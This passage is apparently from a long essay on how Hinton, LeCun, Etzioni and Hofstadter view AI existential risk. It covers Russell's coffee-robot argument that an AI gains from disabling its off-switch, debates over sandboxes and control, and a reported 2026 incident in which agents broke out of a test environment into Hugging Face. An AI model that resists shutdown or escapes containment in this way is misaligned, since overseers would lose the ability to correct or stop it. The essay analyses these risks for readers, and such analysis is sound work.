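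He had also extended his argument about learning beyond copies that share what they read, which can still learn only what is in the data. A model could improve without new data, he argued, by reasoning from its beliefs to a new conclusion and correcting itself if that conclusion contradicted something else it believed. AlphaGo had improved in a similar way when it began to generate its own games. His example was from that morning, when an AI had settled a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős with methods from a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply. This partly explains how a machine could go from having more experience than any person, like a doctor who has seen every patient, to out-thinking people. But mathematics is unusually suited to this kind of self-correction, because a proof is either valid or not.

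### A couple of years to adapt

In 2018 Hinton told Ford that he favoured "lots of regulation" of AI but was no expert and had little to offer. In an interview on 6 October 2026, described in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he proposed that developers should have to prove to an independent body that a powerful model is safe before they release it, as drug companies do with new medicines. He thought there might be only one or two years left to set this up. He had just briefed a group of US senators and felt slightly more optimistic afterwards, but pointed out that senators who came to such a meeting were already concerned.

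Hinton did not think AI development would stop, or that people should refuse to use AI. He had recently discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and gave him results within minutes. The work would once have taken him a week.

A week later he told *The Guardian* that "we're creating alien beings" and that people had "a couple of years to adapt to that" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). On the same day he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for a new international organisation to write containment rules for AI models capable of hacking and to log every containment failure. Hinton said that only a few years earlier, rogue agents communicating with one another had seemed like science fiction, "and it's all happened".

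Hinton was also answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Huang had said this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was not making a specific prediction. He said people would not get on a bus if they learned it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

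Huang is right that Hinton has no calculation behind the figure. The bus comparison assumes the 10 per cent, which is the number in dispute. It also suits a passenger who can stay at home better than a world in which, by Hinton's own account, AI development will continue anyway. Hinton admits to a well-known mistake in 2016, when he said AI would be much better than doctors at interpreting medical images within five years. In 2024 he thought this would take another five to ten. But he underestimated progress in language when he gave Bostrom a date of 2070 and told Ford that a convincing two-hour conversation was very unlikely before 2030. These errors in both directions are a reason to distrust his dates, but no particular reason to expect more time.

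Hinton's warnings became more frequent in November. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported on the 3rd that Hinton thought AI could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Hinton added that people might turn out to have been better off never developing AI, and TechRadar used this remark as the headline of *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. He had told Rothman three years earlier that it was "not unreasonable" to say so, and had compared AI to fossil fuels.

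The following week he appeared in Toronto with Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on training AI from people's choices between video clips. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that both men warned that the time left to solve the alignment problem was shrinking fast. In Denmark, Sanganee (2026) reported in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* that Hinton was also due to speak about superintelligence at an informal European Council summit.

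In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 20 November 2026), Hinton said there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity. He thought researchers were close to systems that could develop their own successors without human help, the first stage of Good's intelligence explosion. He was glad that Anthropic talked about the dangers, but he was not convinced by its argument for continuing in case China got there first.

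That is a change from 2023, when he himself cited China as a reason not to sign the pause letter. He now wants to slow AI down, although he still does not believe anyone can stop it. He is also somewhat less hopeless than he was in 2015. He told Kennedy that people could still do many things to prevent the worst, and that they were not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI.

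## Yann LeCun: objections to the argument itself

Yann LeCun worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s and calls him an old friend, but he has never shared Hinton's alarm. He joined Facebook in 2013 to set up its AI laboratory and stayed with the company, now called Meta, until late 2025. In 2018 he told Ford that human-level AI was inevitable and might take 50 or 100 years. Even so, he relied much less than Ng did on the argument that the problem was too remote to work on, and most of his objections, if they are right, would still hold if human-level AI arrived next year.

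### The answer to Bostrom in 2018

LeCun told Ford that the one thing people should not worry about was "the Terminator scenario", in which a machine escapes control and robots decide to take over the world. He said the desire to take over was correlated with testosterone and had nothing to do with intelligence, and he cited American politics as a clear example.

LeCun's claim that intelligence does not bring a lust for power fits quite well with Bostrom's first premise, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. By the same reasoning, intelligence need not bring kindness either. LeCun meant his claim as an objection to the second premise, that machines with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. But that premise is about what a planner would find useful, whatever it wants. When Ford pointed this out, naming Bostrom,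 LeCun replied that it sounded unrealistic that people clever enough to build such a machine would begin by telling it to make as many paper clips as it could.

After Ford said the paper clips were a cartoonish example, LeCun gave a better answer. Bostrom's scenarios, he said, are based on the assumption that engineers must correctly write a machine's objective function, the formula that scores how well it is doing, in advance. People, by contrast, have instincts to eat, breathe and reproduce, but learn much of their behaviour and most of their values. He thought engineers could train machines to behave well, as parents train children.

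That is an objection to Bostrom's conclusion that the control problem is hard, and it anticipated how companies now train language models. But parents start with a child who already has human instincts, and they remain more capable than the child for many years. Bostrom also expected a capable planner to protect its existing goals, so the training would have to succeed before the machine could resist it.

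LeCun's second argument against the same conclusion was that worrying about control in 2018 was like worrying about brakes and safety belts before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine, and that the engine was considerably harder to invent. Bostrom suspected that control would take longer to solve than AI itself. Neither man had much evidence, since nobody had built the kind of AI they were discussing. The comparison with brakes favours LeCun because it leaves out the possibility that an AI would resist being controlled.

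He rejected a fast takeoff, Bostrom's third premise, "absolutely". He agreed that machines were already helping engineers design the next generation and that this would accelerate. But he said that "some sort of differential equation" governs technological progress, and that people who expect a fast takeoff leave out its friction terms. Every physical process eventually saturates, if only because it runs out of resources. He did not write the equation down, but the simplest one that behaves like this is

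dI/dt = r × I × (1 − I/K)

where I is the capability of the machines, r is how fast it grows at first, and K is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while I is small and slows down as I approaches K. LeCun must be right that there is some ceiling. The equation does not tell us whether it is slightly above human ability or far beyond it. Friction might stretch a takeoff from weeks to decades, which would give engineers time to find and fix faults, but machines would still surpass people in the end.

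Finally, LeCun objected to the idea that humanity would get no second chance. Viruses are extremely stupid but can still kill people because they are specialised for it, and LeCun said people could likewise build a specialised AI to destroy a general one that had gone wrong. "I just think that every issue has its own solution built in," he told Ford. This is his weakest argument, because somebody would have to build the defensive AI in time and keep it under control, and a general system could build specialised machines of its own.

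### The coffee robot

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the point about dominance in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which appeared in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people connect intelligence with dominance because of how primates evolved. Among our ancestors, intelligence helped individuals rise in the group and have more offspring. But among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live largely alone. AI did not go through natural selection, so it had no need to develop a survival instinct. They concluded that even in the worst case, robots would stay under human command. They thought weapons, lost jobs and inequality deserved more concern.

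LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long argument that followed in the comments. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would reduce the money it made. Russell added an example in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

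A little algebra makes the dispute easier to follow. Say the coffee is worth V to the robot, p is the chance that the human switches it off first, and c is whatever pressing the button costs the robot. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect a reward of (1 − p)V. If it presses the button, it gets V − c. So it will press the button when

pV > c

In Russell's example, pressing the button has no downside for the robot, so any chance of being switched off, however small, is reason enough to press it. The robot doesn't need hatred or a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

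LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. Most of his reply amounts to saying that engineers would make c very large. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave no way to add more later. He argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He added that, if all else failed, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine designed only to neutralise it would win every time, given similar computing resources.

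LeCun was also annoyed that Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained the point to him "in very simple terms". He answered that he understood it perfectly well but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are brilliant enough to build superintelligence and foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

Zador thought c would be large anyway, because a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation. He added that people could build robots solely to protect themselves from other robots, and that if the coffee robot were all-powerful, it could put a forcefield around its off switch and leave everyone alone. Russell found the armed protectors "frankly terrifying", and said that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to prevent.

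The risk of retaliation gets smaller as the machine gets stronger, so it protects people least from the strongest machines. LeCun's safeguards do not weaken in this way, but they cover only harms that somebody has anticipated. Richard Mallah objected that there are too many possible harms to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build a machine that did not share human values. Russell replied that engineers were doing it all the time, citing social media software that maximised clicks.

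LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his case, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, something LeCun had just said only a stupid person would do. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had appeared and people had corrected them. The example supports both of them, because capable engineers do choose bad objectives, and in this case they were able to change them. But Facebook's software could not anticipate the change and try to prevent it, so the example doesn't show whether engineers could correct a machine that plans.

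LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, saying that nobody had designed fossil fuel companies to threaten humanity, but that they had pursued profit, begun planning for global warming five decades earlier, and outwitted everyone else. LeCun thought the problems Russell described were legal and economic and had nothing to do with AI itself. He suggested that machines would be easier to govern than companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas education and laws influence people only from outside.

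Both sides made concessions. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard, that people would make mistakes, and that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. Objectives therefore have to remain open to correction. Zador agreed that aligning a machine's values with people's was important and unsolved. Bengio, whose position was between the two sides, granted that people have much more control over machines than over one another. He thought it was reasonable to expect a solution, and said dangerous machines were "not for tomorrow". Russell conceded the least, but acknowledged that Facebook had managed to reset its objective.

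Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. LeCun said the disagreement was instead about how likely people were to accidentally build a system they could not modify, with a bad objective and enough power to threaten humanity.

Bengio made two further points that LeCun did not really answer. LeCun had proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, and compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a network trained to judge another network's output. Bengio, whose group had invented the technique, replied that such judges tend to be biased and that training a network against a fixed judge does not work. He also observed that weak agents make limited, local mistakes, but that as agents become more powerful, their mistakes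 do more harm and leave less time to react.

LeCun did once argue that the problem was too far off to debate. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to its training objective. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". That was a fair description of AI in 2019, but it is much less accurate now that companies sell agents that make plans and carry them out over many hours.

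### Turbojets in Toronto

LeCun's language became stronger after ChatGPT. In June 2023, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) contrasted this phrase with a survey of worried executives. On 22 June, at the public Munk Debate in Toronto, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat.

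Rudyard Griffiths of the Canadian outlet The Hub interviewed the speakers before they went on stage. LeCun said he would try to persuade the audience that safe AI was "just another engineering problem". He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had invented its design to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Engineers had since put enormous effort into making turbojets reliable, he said, and people now fly without worrying. He said engineers would build AI systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off part of a computer), and make them smarter step by step, so AI would not simply emerge one day.

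If that failed, LeCun said, "we're just not going to build it". Engineers in the 1950s had worked on nuclear-powered cars and rockets and given them up as too dangerous. He saw no incentive to build dangerous machines by default, because nobody would want them. He expected people who do want to cause harm to be outnumbered by good people, who would have more funding and more powerful AI.

Tegmark gave the best reply to this in his interview. Like Hinton's colleague Duvenaud, he expected competition to push companies and armies into handing their decisions to AI. They would then have an incentive to build dangerous machines, because a machine can be useful to its owner even if it endangers everyone. Nuclear weapons are similar, and governments built thousands of them even though they gave up nuclear cars.

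LeCun agreed with the other side about the safety of systems like ChatGPT. He told Griffiths that they were "intrinsically unsafe", and that if making them larger could take them to human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. He did not believe it could, so he wasn't worried. He bet that such models would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that could reason and plan and that people could control more easily. "I have a solution," he said, but he also said that nobody had built it and he did not know whether it worked.

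LeCun's lack of worry about controlling AI therefore depends partly on a forecast about technology, much more than it did in 2018. The bet runs until June 2028. So far, developers have taught language models to reason and plan instead of replacing them, the approach LeCun considered unsafe.

### Why language models should fail, and what should replace them

LeCun has several reasons for thinking that language models are not a path to human-level AI. One is that they produce text a piece at a time, each piece called a token and roughly the length of a short word. In talks in 2023, he argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and errors are independent, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

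(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but errors are not independent, and a model can correct its earlier mistakes. Models now produce very long chains of reasoning that end in the right answer, which would be practically impossible if the formula described them.

His other main argument is about data. In an interview reported by 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on 30 November, he compared a large language model with a four-year-old child:

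- The model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token this comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100.
- The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. That is 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes, or about 115 terabytes.

LeCun argues that a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what people know about how the physical world works. His comparison also weakens Ng's 2015 claim that people learn from far less data than machines, since in LeCun's view people learn from a similar amount of a different kind of data.

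However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, while much of the text on the internet is the result of other people's thinking. Children born blind develop human-level intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. And the conclusion applies only to models trained on text, whereas developers also use images, sound and video.

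LeCun described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper from 2022, and later called it objective-driven AI. Its central part is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the system takes a certain action. The system works in a loop:

1. It estimates the current state of the world from what it perceives.
2. It considers a sequence of actions and uses the world model to predict the states they would lead to.
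3. It adds up a cost for those states. One part of the cost measures how far the system is from finishing its task. The other parts are guardrails, which become large if, for example, somebody might get hurt.
4. It looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost and carries out the first action, then starts again.

In symbols, it chooses actions a₁, a₂, … to minimise

Σ [ task(sₜ) + guardrail₁(sₜ) + guardrail₂(sₜ) + … ]

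where sₜ is the predicted state at step t. Engineers would fix some of these terms permanently and train others, as LeCun had suggested to Ford with his comparison to children. To predict states, he favours a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. It learns to predict a summary of what comes next and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

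LeCun's system has an advantage over a language model because its guardrails apply each time it acts. Training makes a language model less likely to produce bad output but places no explicit limit on what it can do. The disadvantage is that LeCun's system is a planner that searches for the best way to reach a goal, which is the sort of machine Bostrom's second premise is about. The guardrails are the c in the coffee example. They protect people only if the world model predicts harm correctly and the terms cover it, and a system that searches hard for a low cost may find cases where either condition fails. Bengio raised this problem about fixed judges in 2019, and his Scientist AI is partly an attempt to avoid it.

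### Leaving Meta

LeCun left Meta late in 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which builds world models. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, a report from a summit in July, Dina (2026) wrote that LeCun left because he considers language models a dead end. In a lecture covered by Brown University (2026) in April, he said companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that such models would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". AMI Labs had recently raised more than $1 billion.

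LeCun accepts that language models are useful. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference in Paris that they were superhuman at translation and some coding. He blamed the industry's faith in them on companies hiring the same engineers and chasing the same benchmarks. In Seoul on 12 October, he said language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

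LeCun's own research offers some support. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that on 29 October LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which a small model with well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This is evidence that data can matter more than size, but it does not settle how far large models can get by other means, or how much harm they could do without a good picture of the physical world.

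### The agents and the Riemann hypothesis

Two events in 2026 tested LeCun's position more directly. One was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Ng had treated as an engineering fault. LeCun largely agreed. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes that should have contained them were "leaky and horribly designed".

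If the agents broke into another company while doing what OpenAI asked, that is very close to what Russell had warned about. LeCun had argued in 2019 that nobody competent would build a powerful machine without proper safeguards, and in 2023 that a sandbox would hold early systems while engineers improved them. By his own account, one of the richest AI companies then built a bad one. He can fairly reply that people found the fault and survived it, as they did when early jetliners lost their wings. But this reply holds only if mistakes stay small enough to learn from, which Bengio had doubted in 2019. By September 2026 Bengio regarded autonomous agents as the central threat, according to The Korea Times.

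The other event was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old question about how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he chose the two ideas to combine and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. One week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

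Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied sarcastically that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice 2026, *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver*). He is right that one proof, with a mathematician choosing the approach, does not show that a system exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. But the ability to drive is a strange test of whether an AI is dangerous, since the agents that got into Hugging Face did not need it.

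In Seoul, a month before the proof, LeCun said that AI mostly replays knowledge people have accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He did not think a system with superhuman powers could suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in many separate fields.

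LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a large one. In both fields, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so a model can practise against the checker for as long as its developers can pay for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks the methods behind the proof should work for anything that can be tested definitively, including making AI better at making AI. If so, LeCun's two exceptions are the skills that Good's intelligence explosion would need first. LeCun could still answer that AI research also takes chips, electricity and slow experiments. This is his old argument about friction, and his case now depends on it more than on the claim that language models only repeat what they have read.

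### Why the evidence did not move him

LeCun told Griffiths in 2023 that ChatGPT surprised the public because it appeared suddenly as a product, whereas researchers had seen the main advances two or three years earlier. He granted that very large models had some unexpected properties, but he found them "not entirely surprising". His explanation fits him better than it fits researchers in general, since Bengio and Hinton were both surprised.

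LeCun also thought the new evidence was relevant only to Hinton's old view. He said Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" on realising that human-level AI might be about 20 years away rather than 50 or 100, and suddenly had to think about consequences that had not worried him before. LeCun said he had been thinking about those consequences for a long time and did not believe that an intelligent system would necessarily dominate.

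Hinton had doubted since 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine, and Bengio had accepted Russell's argument in 2019, so a shorter timeline was enough to alarm them. LeCun had rejected the argument about control, so a shorter timeline gave him no similar reason for alarm. He also did not think language models led to human-level AI, so their progress, including ChatGPT, did not shorten his timeline much.

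Critics find this combination complacent. Tegmark told Griffiths that he had not expected so much "risk denialism" when he wrote *Life 3.0*, and compared it to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. He thought it was inconsistent to admit that nobody understands how these systems work and still be sure that superhuman AI is far away. A reader of the 2019 debate gave a less psychological explanation, that sceptics like LeCun expect alignment to be easy and control to be easy enough to make up for any gaps. That seems closer to what LeCun says, since he trusts engineers to find faults by building things and has watched them do so throughout his career.

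LeCun has attributed his opponents' views to their motives at least since he told Ford that Elon Musk wants to save humanity and might need an existential threat to save it from. While at Meta, he said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warns about AI while building it, must be dishonest or have a "huge superiority complex", The Decoder reported. By October 2026 he was calling Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes extinction risks very seriously.

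In May 2026 LeCun advised people not to listen to AI executives about jobs, because they had a "vested interest" in making their products look powerful, according to Fortune (2026). In October he called their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If it is such bad marketing, a commercial motive does little to explain it, though executives might exaggerate job losses for profit and still believe in the risk of extinction.

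The same suspicion applies to LeCun. For twelve years he worked for Facebook (now Meta), which had much to lose from strict rules on AI. He now chairs AMI Labs, whose investors are betting more than $1 billion that language models are a dead end and would not welcome a statement that these models are about to become dangerous. These interests are a reason to check his technical claims carefully, but they don't explain where his views came from. Nearly all his objections are already in the 2018 interview, years before AMI Labs existed, and Zador, who did not work for Facebook, endorsed the central one.

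## Oren Etzioni, Douglas Hofstadter and other comparison cases

Oren Etzioni and Douglas Hofstadter both spent years pointing out how little machines understood, but they reacted differently to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hofstadter said in 2023 that the new models had upset his beliefs and terrified him. Etzioni had published a list of warning signs, but he still considered existential risk hypothetical after one of them clearly appeared. Neither man helped build deep learning, so their reactions help test explanations drawn only from people who did.

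### The poll of AAAI fellows

On 20 September 2016, Etzioni responded to Bostrom's book in *MIT Technology Review* with an article headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He was running the Allen Institute for AI at the time and had sat on the 2009 Asilomar panel. He complained that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of AI researchers, and he offered his own survey.

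AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Oren Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, members it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) answered. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose never.

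Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that standard, 92.5 per cent of the fellows saw no foreseeable threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, so Etzioni was counting him among the experts who saw no threat. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one in his poll of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that most experts also expect the worst of climate change to be more than 25 years off, and nobody takes this as a reason to ignore it. They wrote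 that Etzioni's figures would equally support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

They were right about this, and the question also forced each person to pick one period. Someone who saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 60 per cent chance of it later would have had to choose "more than 25 years". Hinton, who was gloomy about control but thought AI was decades away, could have given the same answer as a researcher who saw no danger. Bostrom's poll had its own weakness, since only 29 of the 100 researchers replied, and people who worry about a subject may be more likely to answer questions about it.

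Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He was glad that everyone agreed the risk should be judged by data. He wrote that they differed on many details and that "time will tell", but did not address the objection that his data were about when superintelligence would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

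### Canaries

In February 2020 Etzioni published a second article in *MIT Technology Review*, proposing several "canaries in the coal mines of AI", developments that would warn people of a coming breakthrough. He later explained that he wrote it because he was tired of a debate in which one side said superintelligence was a long way off and the other asked how they knew. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence…”*, a post on LessWrong, preserves the full text with a critic's comments between the paragraphs.

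Etzioni ruled out victories at games as warning signs of human-level AI. He credited AlphaGo's win to the people at DeepMind, because they had framed the problem and designed the solution. He said that calling this machine learning was like saying that baby penguins know how to fish, when their parents catch the fish, digest it and put it in their mouths. He also ruled out the full Turing test, because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence, which would be too late for a warning.

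| Warning sign | What Etzioni required | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that set up their own learning problems | A program that decides what to learn, labels the data and defines the measure of error | Largely here. Agents can design and run such experiments, but people usually supply the aim |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level | Partly here. Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, but not everywhere a person could drive |
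| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues, across a wide range of cases | Partly here. Chatbots diagnose well in written consultations, but none does a doctor's whole job |
| Conversation | "A substantive dialogue on a rich topic" with an assistant like Alexa | Here since ChatGPT in November 2022 |

The verdict on learning problems is the most open to dispute. Hinton says he gave GPT a thirty-year-old idea and got back a designed experiment with results, which is close to what Etzioni described, but the idea was Hinton's. Etzioni's example of human learning began with a motive, a teenager's wish to drive so that she can be independent of her parents, and nobody has shown that a model has motives of that kind.

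Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. To answer, a program has to work out that "it" means the trophy. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." Etzioni wrote that it is hard to believe AI is about to take over the world when it cannot understand the word "it". A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had already raised the best score on such puzzles from 63 to 71 per cent, against about 92 per cent for people. Within three years, a free chatbot could solve most of them.

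Etzioni did not see this coming even when it was close. In October 2020 he discussed GPT-3, the model that came before ChatGPT, with the philosopher John Etchemendy in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He called the excitement "déjà vu all over again", because people in the 1950s had thought human-level intelligence was near when a program proved theorems in logic. He said that GPT-3 only computed which word was likely to come next and could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old could. He also said that no canary had fallen, and that he would begin a proper Turing test by giving the program the SAT, the American college entrance exam. GPT-4 took the SAT two and a half years later and scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics.

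Etzioni was right that researchers had been overexcited several times before. But past false alarms are a poor guide to which alarm will be real, which is why he had proposed the canaries.

The LessWrong critic objected most strongly to the end of the article, where Etzioni promised that after a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic thought that a machine able to do a doctor's whole job would leave very little time, and that off-switches were a much harder problem than Etzioni supposed, as Russell's coffee robot illustrates. So far the evidence supports the critic on off-switches but does not settle how much time there would be. Three years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test environment, but those agents were not human-level AI, and people did stop them.

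Etzioni also dismissed the argument that even a very unlikely disaster may be worth preparing for. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the claim that people should act as if God exists because hell would be infinitely bad. By the same reasoning, he wrote, one could posit a god who punishes every Christian act, and the two infinities would cancel out. This is a reasonable objection to Bostrom's calculations about vast future populations, but it does not apply to someone who puts the chance of disaster at several per cent. The critic answered it with the home insurance comparison that Russell and his colleagues had used.

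### What Etzioni did when the signs appeared

Etzioni ended his 2020 article with Ng's comparison of the danger to overpopulation on Mars. "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct," he wrote. He was still dismissive after ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. In an article carried by the Oman Observer, he told a reporter that "hypothetical" was "such a polite way of phrasing what I think of the existential risk talk".

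Etzioni could defend discounting conversation as a warning sign. Machines learned to hold a conversation before they could do many other things he had assumed would go with it, so it may have been a poor warning sign. He had also called his list illustrative. But a warning sign is of little use if the person who chose it, as Etzioni did here, decides afterwards that it did not count.

In autumn 2026 Etzioni debated Tegmark in a video for the *New York Post*, and he described the debate in Etzioni (2026), *Etzioni on AI*, a column for the technology site GeekWire. Tegmark attributed the July break-in at Hugging Face to rogue AI, while Etzioni attributed it to human error, as do Ng and LeCun. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

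Etzioni's agreement is not a reversal, since he had proposed rules for AI in *The New York Times* in 2017 and still rejects Tegmark's account of the danger. But he had expected to have ample time for precautions such as limiting what an AI system can reach, and he now recommends such limits for systems already in use.

### Hofstadter before 2023

Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), about minds, mathematics and self-reference, won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many people into AI. He has always held that the mind arises from physical processes in the brain, so he never doubted that a machine could have a mind in principle, but he thought it would take hundreds of years.

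Hofstadter was harshly critical of the AI systems of the time. On 30 January 2018 he published "The Shallowness of Google Translate" in *The Atlantic*. Its subtitle, quoted in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate*, said that simple tests showed the program to be "a long way from real understanding". He wrote that it did not even know that words stand for things.

He said much the same about GPT-3 in a June 2022 article in *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague had asked it absurd questions. Its answers included a world record of 18 hours and 33 minutes for walking across the English Channel, and the claim that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because, he argued, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.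 He inferred that there were no concepts behind its words. He thought a conscious machine was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to this, because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

Hofstadter was writing about understanding and consciousness. He did not tell anyone to stop worrying about losing control of AI, so this was not the kind of dismissal Ng or LeCun made.

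### Hofstadter in 2023

About a year later, Hofstadter sounded very different in an interview with the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, who posted it on 29 June 2023 (Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*). He said it felt as if his belief systems were collapsing and the whole human race would soon be "eclipsed and left in the dust". Part of him thought this would take five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. He did not know whether the machines would destroy humanity, but found it "certainly conceivable". If they did not, he thought they would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He thought about it practically every day, and it depressed him.

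Hofstadter changed his mind about whether machines understand language, though he still judged them by his old standard. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced grammatical sentences from randomly chosen words, and had wondered why its sentences meant nothing while his own did. He decided that symbols have meaning when they keep track of things in the world, consistently and over a long time. By 2023 he thought the chatbots' words largely did this. He had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1, but such nonsense was getting rarer. He reasoned that if the words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, which implies some thinking and therefore some degree of consciousness.

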